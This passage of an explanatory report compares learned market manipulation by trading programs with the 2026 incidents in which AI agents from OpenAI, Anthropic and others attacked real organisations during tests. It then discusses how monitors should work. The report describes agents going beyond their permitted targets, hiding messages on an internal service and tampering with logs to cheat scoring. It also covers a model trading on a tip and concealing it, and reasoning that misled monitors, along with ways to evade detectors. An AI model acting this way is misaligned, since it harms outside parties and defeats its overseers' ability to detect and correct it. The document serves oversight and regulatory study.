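| Same learner, steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The learner with all six actions earned more than the fixed spoofing rules. It earned even more with smaller false orders, averaging up to $120,997 a day. Most of the money came from the ten programs that watched the order book. The learner occasionally made enormous losses, probably because someone had filled its false orders. Sarao had complained of the same problem in 2009.

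Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing during training. One method multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 gain with a score of 0.8 counted as $200. The other made suspicious actions less likely. Both methods cut the score to less than a tenth of its previous level and left the learner with about a third of its profit.

That was still about forty times what the honest rules earned. The order-book programs also lost about fifty times what they had lost to the honest rules. The learner may therefore have found another harmful tactic, or a milder form of spoofing, that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledged that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognizes.

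### Manipulation through real trades

Athena manipulated prices with real trades, and a learning program might do the same. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a program trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market where a large trade moves the price less per share than a small one. If a trade moves the price, in cents, by the square root of the number of shares, someone who buys 16 shares one at a time raises the price by 16 cents and pays an average of 8.5 cents above the starting price. Selling all 16 together lowers the price by only 4 cents, to 12 cents above the start. The trader makes 3.5 cents a share, or 56 cents in all, purely by moving the price. If price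 changes were proportional to the size of the trade, the sale would push the price back to where it started and the trader would lose money.

The researchers trained their program on 500 simulated rounds of 21 steps. The program had to start and finish each round with no shares, and it learned to buy for the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. This strategy made a small profit when prices were fairly calm. At the middle of the three volatility levels, the program beat a conventional method that started with the correct equations and had ten times as much data for estimating their parameters.

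No method reliably made a profit unless volatility was less than a fifth of what the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's shares. At the estimated volatility, none made a statistically significant profit, even with full knowledge of the market's rules.

The experiment's design also shaped much of the strategy. The reward formula favoured buying at each step, and the rules forced the final sale. When the researchers changed a sign in the formula, the program sold first instead. The simulated market had no order book, so the program could not have spoofed.

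*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) applied reinforcement learning to spoofing seven years before Byrd. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, its program started with ready-made manipulative actions and learned only when to use them. Byrd's program had to assemble the tactic from ordinary actions.

### Programs that write as well as trade

Traders can also move prices through what they say, as in a pump-and-dump scheme, where someone promotes an asset they own with false or exaggerated claims and then sells it. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning program control of a language model that wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the program chose how much to trade and how positive or negative its next post should be, and the language model wrote the post. Another program read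 a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of their overall sentiment.

Byrd instructed the learning program only to maximize its reward. It learned to write posts that led the other program to trade in ways that suited the learning program's position. The learning program's average profit in a one-hour session was about $533 when it could not post and $803 when it could, an increase of about 50%.

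The 50% figure is rough, because results for most of the shares typically varied by well over $1,000 around the average. Byrd also measured the gain on the same hours of data that the program had trained on. In an earlier test without posts, the program's average profit fell from more than $500 on familiar data to about $20 on new data. The program that read the posts could not learn to ignore them, though a real trader might. In November 2025, Byrd published *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, apparently a later version of this work.

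### Language models as traders

In 2023, Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for deception, had the language model GPT-4 act as a trader at an invented company. The model received a tip about a coming merger and was under pressure to improve its results. Its written reasoning showed that it recognized the problem, but it usually traded on the tip anyway and then hid the reason from its manager.

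That test turned on a single decision. Later studies have followed language models through long series of trades, often alongside other traders.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, put ten AI agents, all using the same Claude model, in a simulated cryptocurrency market. The researchers told one wealthy agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The experiment shows how well a check on individual requests can contain such a scheme, but it does not show that agents invent them, because the researchers assigned this one.

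In half of the eight runs, a language model reviewed each financial request and could allow, flag or block it. The reviewer labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct but blocked only 503 (17.5%) of those. It blocked 46% of the requests it suspected of pump-and-dump, 11% of those it suspected of coordinated manipulation and none of the 41 it suspected of spoofing. These labels were the reviewer's own judgments, so the figures do not measure how many requests were manipulative.

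In one run, the wealthy agent launched a token named MOON and privately asked the promoter to build enthusiasm for it. The promoter publicly predicted that the token would rise three- to fivefold, and a small investor bought some. In the next round, the reviewer blocked sales by the wealthy agent and the promoter, but both announced that they had sold anyway. Much later, the reviewer blocked four more attempts by the wealthy agent to sell. It flagged the next attempt without blocking it, and by the end of that round the agent's tokens were gone. The reviewer saw one agent's requests and some of that agent's messages, but could not connect them with what the other agents had written.

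### TradeGauntlet

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of control on three kinds of trader in a simulated order book. A gate checks an order before it reaches the market and can reject it. A detector searches the record afterwards and raises an alert.

| Trader | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with lawful tasks | No spoofing alerts, but some alerts for trading with their own orders |
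| A fixed script that placed and cancelled false orders | Checks on individual orders and on layering missed it on all 40 price paths, while a check on total size caught it on all 40 |
| False-order schedules found by an automated search | The detector's fixed rules missed all 2,400 test sessions, while a detector trained on examples caught them all |

The two Claude models, Haiku (1,440 sessions) and Sonnet (240 sessions), either bought a set quantity cheaply or acted as market makers. When Sonnet acted as a market maker without a gate, it traded with its own orders in 12 of 60 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct made this less common. The gates prevented it completely but reduced the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%.

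When a gate limits orders, the absence of alerts proves little. One gate in the study limited a trader's unfilled orders on each side to twice the usual quantity at the best prices, while one alert required three times the usual quantity. Orders that passed the gate could never trigger that alert, whatever the trader was trying to do. A broker using both would report no such alerts, however good or bad its detector was.

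The researchers rewarded the automated search for gains from moving the price and penalized it heavily for triggering alerts. It found ways to keep much of the gain without triggering alerts. This resembles the learning in Byrd's experiments, except that here the researchers had made evasion part of the goal. A firm might do something similar by accident if it trained a trading program to avoid the firm's own compliance alerts. Byrd's reward method carries the same risk, since a program can raise its reward either by trading honestly or by manipulating in ways the detector misses.

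The evasive schedules lost money overall because their real trades cost more than the false orders gained. On real price data, schedules designed without a gate set off alerts in more than half of the periods tested. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports a similar pattern in work by Wang and Wellman, in which spoofing that adapted to better detectors became less effective.

The detector trained on examples wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because it had trained on schedules of the same type.

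When asked to design an evasive schedule itself, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds. The refusals are reassuring, but they cover only one model and one prompt, and an ordinary search program found such schedules without a language model.

### Evidence when nobody chose the tactic

An exchange could probably still flag a program that learned to spoof. Byrd's detector scored his learning program almost as high as his hand-written spoofing rules, and an alert like the one ICE used on Coscia depends only on the sequence of orders. So the first flag might come as early as in other cases.

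Manipulation would be harder to recognize without evidence like Sarao's e-mails or the testimony of Coscia's programmer. A firm that had asked its program only for profit could truthfully say that it had never asked for false orders. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarizes the scholar Lin's warning that AI creates market threats "too opaque to understand".

Access to source code, which the CFTC sought in Regulation AT, would help less with a program that learns than it would have with Coscia's. The code would show the reward formula and the permitted actions, but the tactic would be in the estimates the program had learned.

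Investigators could still look for several kinds of evidence:

- training records that show when the pattern appeared and who saw the results;
- alerts, complaints and questions that reached the firm while the program was running; and
- dated copies of the program, which they could test in a simulated market.

With the last of these, they could retrain the program in a market where nobody reacted to the order book. If it stopped placing and cancelling large orders, those orders had probably been valuable because they misled others. This would help explain the tactic but would not prove that any person intended it. The test would work only if the firm had kept the right copies, because a program that continues to learn may behave differently a week later.

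A language model may leave more evidence. Its transcript stores its actions, the results it received and any written reasoning, and might contain a statement like the one in Apollo's test. But a firm can run a model without written reasoning, as Nandi and colleagues did. They could replay every session exactly from their saved records, but those records didn't include a full account of the reasons for the orders.

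### Whose intent counts

The US spoofing ban requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades. Byrd pointed out that the CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading, so spoofing that a program learned by accident may not break the ban. The program has no obvious equivalent of intent. Byrd's learner chose each action separately, so when it placed a bid, it had not yet chosen to cancel it, though its estimates made a later cancellation likely.

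Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarizes an article by Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm, arguing that liability depends on attributing conduct to people and assessing their intent and control. According to Davis Polk, he wrote in another article that the law on manipulation assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could replace scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, when no person is behind a financial crime.

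The law on collusion has a similar gap. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI traders with better information could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends. Knowledge at Wharton also reported that earlier research found AI traders can collude "even without explicit coordination that violates antitrust regulations". Goldstein, one of the researchers, adds in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that simulated programs have found ways to manipulate prices for profit.

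Prosecutors could look instead at what the people in charge knew. If an exchange warned a firm that its program appeared to be spoofing and the firm left it running, the firm could no longer claim to be surprised. This approach would not cover anything the program did before the warning. It would also give firms a reason to avoid examining their own programs too closely.

Regulators could also rely on rules that do not require proof of intent. FINRA's layering rule describes a sequence of orders, and ICE stopped Coscia under a general rule against disorderly trading. Brokers must also supervise trading, and Nandi and colleagues note that FINRA applies its existing obligations to generative AI. A regulator could therefore punish poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Byrd proposed that regulators recommend or require the use of several detectors to guide a program's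 behaviour, as a best effort to avoid accidental manipulation.

Rules based only on trading patterns would be easier to enforce, but the intent requirement protects honest traders who cancel many orders. A pattern-based rule might have penalized the market maker that TradeGauntlet's detector wrongly flagged. The strongest case is for using such rules to stop a program quickly, while still requiring proof of intent before sending anyone to prison.

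The CFTC has only begun to address the question. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported that a forum on 28 October would consider whether and how the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for others. At the forum, the chairman, Michael Selig, asked who is accountable for such software, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he also asked the industry for its views.

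### Reasons for doubt

The simulated markets were much simpler than real ones. The ten programs that lost money to Byrd's learner followed fixed rules, whereas real firms can adapt, as GSA did in the Swift Trade case. Nandi and colleagues also ran a test in ABIDES, a market simulator that Byrd helped create. False orders near the best price moved that price slightly, but making the orders six times as large did not move it further. If real markets behave that way, large false orders would earn less than simpler models predict.

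AI agents can cause this problem without replacing professional traders. Traders also doubt that agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*. Some brokers already let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders, as Nandi and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning, which needs no language model, is already widespread in trading, according to Tsaknaki and colleagues.

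As of early December 2026, no known public enforcement case is based on manipulation that a program learned on its own. This is weak evidence that no program has done so, because the market cases typically took about five years to become public, and most schemes that began after 2021 would probably still be hidden. Firms that settle also rarely have to explain how their programs arrived at a tactic, so a public case could involve learned manipulation without anyone outside the firm knowing.

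## The AI agent incidents of 2026, measured by the same dates

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each announced that AI agents had acted against outside companies or people during cybersecurity tests. The announcements came between ten days and about eight months after the misconduct began, compared with a median of more than five years in the market cases.

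The agents' task was to break into practice targets. Misconduct here means going beyond those targets or getting around the limits of the test, whatever the agent intended.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI released the report on 26 August, the same day that the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis.

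| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent leaves a file on an internal OpenAI service meant for downloading software |
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the service and fails |
| 12 to 13 May | Agents begin using the service to leave each other messages |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
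| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | The service fails, and responders shut it down and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
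| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack |

Someone at OpenAI noticed the activity 18 days after 8 May, and the company took another 54 days to stop it. Three-quarters of the delay came after that person noticed, much as in the market cases. OpenAI announced the incident 74 days after it began.

Recognition could be dated to either 5 July or 20 July. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service, and they cancelled the agents' credentials. They had clearly concluded that something was wrong, so using this date gives a detection lag of 58 days. But they did not know that agents were also a danger to other companies. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, 73 days after the onset and nine days after the intrusion began.

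### The warnings before the intrusion

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, shows that on 11 June, about two weeks after a team first flagged the activity in late May, OpenAI began training the unusually persistent model that later drove the attack. During that training, agents could still exchange messages and reach the internet through the service. OpenAI concluded that the training had reinforced the use of improvised channels and had probably made agents more likely to think of using the service this way during tests. An earlier response might have kept that experience out of the model's training.

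The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The alert must have been easy to explain away, because people expect a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking. Agents launched from 7 July onwards carried out the intrusion, so stopping that one run would not have prevented it. Keeping the whole test switched off until someone understood the messages might have prevented it.

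The July outage forced OpenAI to look more closely. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though responders had identified it a week earlier. The Supreme Court described a similar difficulty in *Gabelli*, when it asked whose knowledge should count as the government's. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

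The alert that ended the activity concerned the agents' actions inside OpenAI's own systems and had little to do with Hugging Face. OpenAI says those actions did not contribute to the attack. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems in that time.

The two companies each held part of the evidence. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, and Willison's timeline to 16 July.) On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had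 to talk to each other to put the evidence together. Evidence of market manipulation can be split in the same way when a manipulator trades on two exchanges.

### Why the start date differs

The length of the delay depends on whose records one uses.

| Starting point | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|
| 20 April: the first file left by an agent | 90 |
| 8 May: the first known attempt to reach the internet through the service | 72 |
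| About 26 May: the first flag | 54 |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet after the tests resume | 11 |
| 11 July: agents break into Hugging Face | 8 |

OpenAI could search its agents' past activity as far back as April. Hugging Face could record only what reached its own systems, so its records of the attack begin in July. Agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the later attack.

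OpenAI's report also uses more than one start date. The opening summary begins the incident on 8 July, the section on earlier activity begins on 8 May, and the list of events at the end begins on 20 April. The best onset date is 8 May, because that is when an agent tried to get around a restriction. The file left on 20 April may have been an early sign of the same behaviour, but it does not by itself show that an agent was trying to break a rule.

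### What METR found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for the answers.

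The evidence was explicit. One agent's written reasoning included the words "We've found other agents!" Others recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Investigators would probably have no such statement from a trading program that had taught itself to spoof. Like CME with Sarao's orders, OpenAI already had the records it needed but had not put them together in time.

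METR also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records. If they refer to the same copies, an investigator who relied entirely on the transcripts could have missed something.

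The investigation does little to explain why OpenAI took so long, because OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates of the first flag and the final alert, and for the advice on 27 June. In the Swift Trade case, by contrast, witnesses testified to a tribunal about who had noticed what.

### Anthropic's four incidents

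OpenAI's announcement of an incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for its own. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of outside organizations. It told the organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

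The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so its detection lag was between about 12 and 16 weeks. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. One of the models had also published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. The removal did not alert Anthropic to the incident, and Anthropic later explained to PyPI what had happened.

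These cases have no stop date in the sense used for the market cases, because nobody intervened while the models were acting. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The April runs had been over for months by the time Anthropic halted its tests in July.

Some of the transcripts contained plain evidence from the beginning. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 targeted the same real company. In each, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and then carried on. This evidence was as useful to an investigator as Sarao's e-mails, and Anthropic could read it without a court order.

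Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) helps explain why nobody had. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents found in July involved six runs. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of all runs (an invented figure), the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

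1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.059, or about 6%

Checking 10% would have raised the chance to about 47%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognize the problem.

The search in July also missed an incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to look for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose its findings quickly, but the agents overlooked a set of test runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

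The oldest incident was therefore the last to come to light. It went undetected for six to eight months, about twice as long as the April incidents. Anyone relying on the July announcement would have dated the onset about three months too late, just as Scotiabank's first settlement dated the start of its spoofing too late.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. Claude had been wrongly told during the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, and had apparently believed it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and by being willing to risk harm to complete the task.

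The change came partly from experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the PyPI package. Researchers restarted it from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate test, researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely than the original model had been to recognize that the results came from a real system.

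One finding from July was that an unreleased research model had stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic had cited this as grounds for cautious optimism, but when researchers reran the episode, the model usually continued. Anthropic now says that the original outcome may have been lucky. Opus 4.7 did better, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

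Anthropic admitted that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had said. Regulators made a similar mistake with Sarao and Swift Trade, whose explanations they could have compared with the order records. Unlike the regulators, Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks.

None of this changes the date of recognition much. By 24 July the company knew that its models had entered real systems without permission, even if it had not worked out why. But a wrong explanation can still delay the right remedy, because a company that blames only its test setup will fix the setup and may leave the model unchanged.

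METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks and with access to Anthropic's staff. It does not appear to have published any findings from that work by early December. In October it published a more limited review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied only on the company's internal risk report from August, so it does not independently confirm the dates.

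### The UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

AISI had the shortest delay. It was testing several companies' models with internet access deliberately switched on, and the misconduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI published the report on 4 August, ten days after the misconduct began.

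It had run the test 122 times and found 19 unauthorized actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press maintainers to get it approved. One of the maintainers refused.

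That refusal may have been the first flag, although AISI did not date it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), someone outside the project also examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but the model carried on. XenoSpectrum says this run ended when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. If so, AISI's intervention stopped the other runs but not the most serious one.

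On 24 July, Anthropic learned what Mythos 5 could do with an internet connection. It had already stopped its own tests when the same model began acting against real people in AISI's test the next day. AISI was in a similar position to Swift Trade's second broker, which took on a client without knowing about the limits the first broker had imposed. A prompt warning from Anthropic to everyone testing the model might have prevented the incident.

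AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. AISI (2026) treated the model's failure to respect limits as one cause of the incident, alongside the weaknesses in AISI's own security.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported on Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express on Google's in September. Without onset dates, the detection lags can't be calculated, so the comparison below leaves out both cases.

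### Comparison with the market cases

| Incident | Onset | First flag | Recognition | Stop | Disclosure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 May | About 26 May | 5 July (own systems), 20 July (Hugging Face) | 19 July | 21 July | A monitoring alert, then contact with the victim |
| Anthropic, first three | April or later | Unknown | 24 July | None | 30 July | A search of old transcripts |
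| Anthropic, fourth | January | Unknown | August | None | 9 September | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | By 28 July | 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | A security alert |

The slowest of these incidents became public in less than half the time the fastest market case took. Most of that difference came from the last step, public disclosure. OpenAI stopped its agents 72 days after the incident began, and Coscia used his programs for 71 days before ICE raised concerns. OpenAI then told the public within two days, while the authorities took another 21 months to announce the penalties against Coscia.

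This difference is unsurprising, because a regulator has to gather evidence against someone who may deny everything and then prove what that person intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI owned the records, could switch off the agents at any time, and had only to describe what had happened, not prove that anyone had broken the law. The fairest comparison is therefore with the early stages of a market case, where the AI incidents were not consistently faster. GSA and UBS noticed Swift Trade's orders within a month, whereas nobody at Anthropic noticed the January incident for at least six months.

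As with the recent market cases, the sample favours short delays, because any 2026 incident that is public by early December must have emerged within about eleven months. The known incidents show that some AI misconduct comes to light within months, but not how much will take years.

The incidents are also not independent of each other. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and found its fourth incident while preparing for the outside investigation that followed. Its detection lags therefore depend heavily on the timing of that announcement. If OpenAI had waited until October, the April incidents might have gone unnoticed for six months instead of three or four. All four of Anthropic's incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may reflect one weakness more than four separate ones.

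Every incident in the table happened during a test, and the organization that ran the test disclosed it. Companies that found something and kept quiet would not appear. Companies that searched and found nothing would have had less to announce, although METR (2026), which also runs tests, reported that an initial check of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Other kinds of misconduct are more common than the table suggests. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

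A delay of days or weeks can also matter more when an agent works quickly. Sarao traded for years, so catching him after one year would have prevented most of his false orders. OpenAI's agents went from running their first commands at Hugging Face to controlling several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert six days after the intrusion ended.

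## What monitoring inside AI companies would need

OpenAI and Anthropic already held the records that later exposed their agents' misconduct, just as CME already held the records of Sarao's orders. To find such misconduct sooner, a company has to link its records to individual agents, check those records without relying on the agents' own explanations, and make someone responsible for stopping a suspicious run. A monitor here is a program, often another AI model, that reads what an agent does or writes and raises alerts.

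### Limits of the market comparison

Every order in an exchange's order book has the same few parts, including price, quantity and time, so a detector can search all traders' orders for one sequence, such as a small trade followed by large cancellations. But an AI agent may edit files, run programs and send requests to other companies' servers, and each system records these actions differently. The SEC faced a similar problem after the Flash Crash, when it had to combine stock market data from many sources.

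Market firms must also keep records, and regulators have defined some offences step by step. An agent's misconduct is harder to define this way because it depends on the task. In a cybersecurity test, an agent may be assigned to break into a practice server, but breaking into a real company's server would be an attack. A monitor needs the limits of the test to tell the two apart. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state those limits in every prompt and give them to the monitor.

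In other ways, an AI company has an easier job than a regulator. It can store the complete transcript of its agent's work, including any written reasoning, whereas investigators obtained Sarao's e-mails years after he wrote them. It can rerun the agent from a chosen point with different evidence, as Anthropic did, and it can end a run without proving intent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By that definition, an agent whose operator keeps full transcripts starts out easier to monitor than an anonymous trader.

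A transcript covers only the agent's side of events. It contains a server's replies, but it may not show who owns the server or what damage the agent did there.

### Connecting actions to one agent

Investigators need to know which actions came from the same source. Sarao used four brokers over the years, so no single broker had all his orders. For US shares, the Consolidated Audit Trail solves this by giving each customer one code that applies at every broker. According to OpenAI, many agents shared one credential by design on the internal service that its agents turned into a message board. The credential alone therefore did not show which agent had acted.

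The agents also used other identities. They created administrator accounts on the service, and responders removed 22 of these accounts on 20 July. At Hugging Face, they used real users' credentials, including some of the 14 that one agent had found in a public dataset and posted for the others. Part of this activity would have looked to Hugging Face like customers logging in.

A company therefore cannot rely on an identity that the agent controls, just as an exchange cannot fully rely on the algorithm codes that trading firms assign themselves. It would be safer for the underlying network to attach a run number to every request an agent sends and to store the record where the agent cannot change it. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with METR, reported that agents had tried to tamper with logs to trick the test's scoring program. With a protected record, staff could use the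 time and destination of a request to match an entry in a victim's log to a particular run, whichever credential the agent had used. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, but mainly to close a route of attack.

Run numbers would also help staff see what several agents were doing together. One transcript might show only that an agent posted a credential, and another only that a different agent used it the next day. The UBS witness in the Swift Trade case described the same difficulty with orders, which looked normal until someone considered them together.

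A company can also use facts it already has to decide which runs to check first. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

Anthropic's January incident had an even plainer warning sign. After the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Neither an unsolved task nor a failed attempt to quit is misconduct, but listing the runs with either feature would have been about as easy as ranking traders by the size of their cancelled orders.

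### Checking actions and explanations separately

Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning, because it may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this approach alongside other methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

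Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. The table gives the share of each model's actions that two of the monitors flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on each action before it happens | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Later review of actions and reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Enough to flag the incident |
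| Later review of actions without reasoning | About 50% | No figure given | None |

The later review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Even a 1% flag rate would mean about 19 flags in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic still counts the incident as a miss, presumably because harmless runs also produce occasional flags.

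By contrast, the monitor flagged the research model only because the model had identified the harm in its written reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research pointing to the same weakness, that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue.

A company should therefore run the check both with and without the reasoning. If an explanation makes a long series of alarming actions look harmless, a person should find out why. Similarly, regulators could have tested Sarao's claim that he traded by hand against the timing of his orders.

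Showing a monitor small pieces of evidence without the preceding context may also help. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result from its run alone judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions.

Training can make written reasoning less reliable, because a model rewarded or penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training but found that it had done it by accident in a fraction of its runs. Byrd's use of a detector during training carried a similar risk. Anthropic says it adapted the monitor it uses during training to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

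In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how monitoring and investigation might become harder. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

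One of AISI's experiments used a monitor that read only actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the results for the most weakly protected simulated environment. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all rounds. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, but it missed enough others that ignoring the reasoning is not a complete solution either.

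OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The study relied on two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write.

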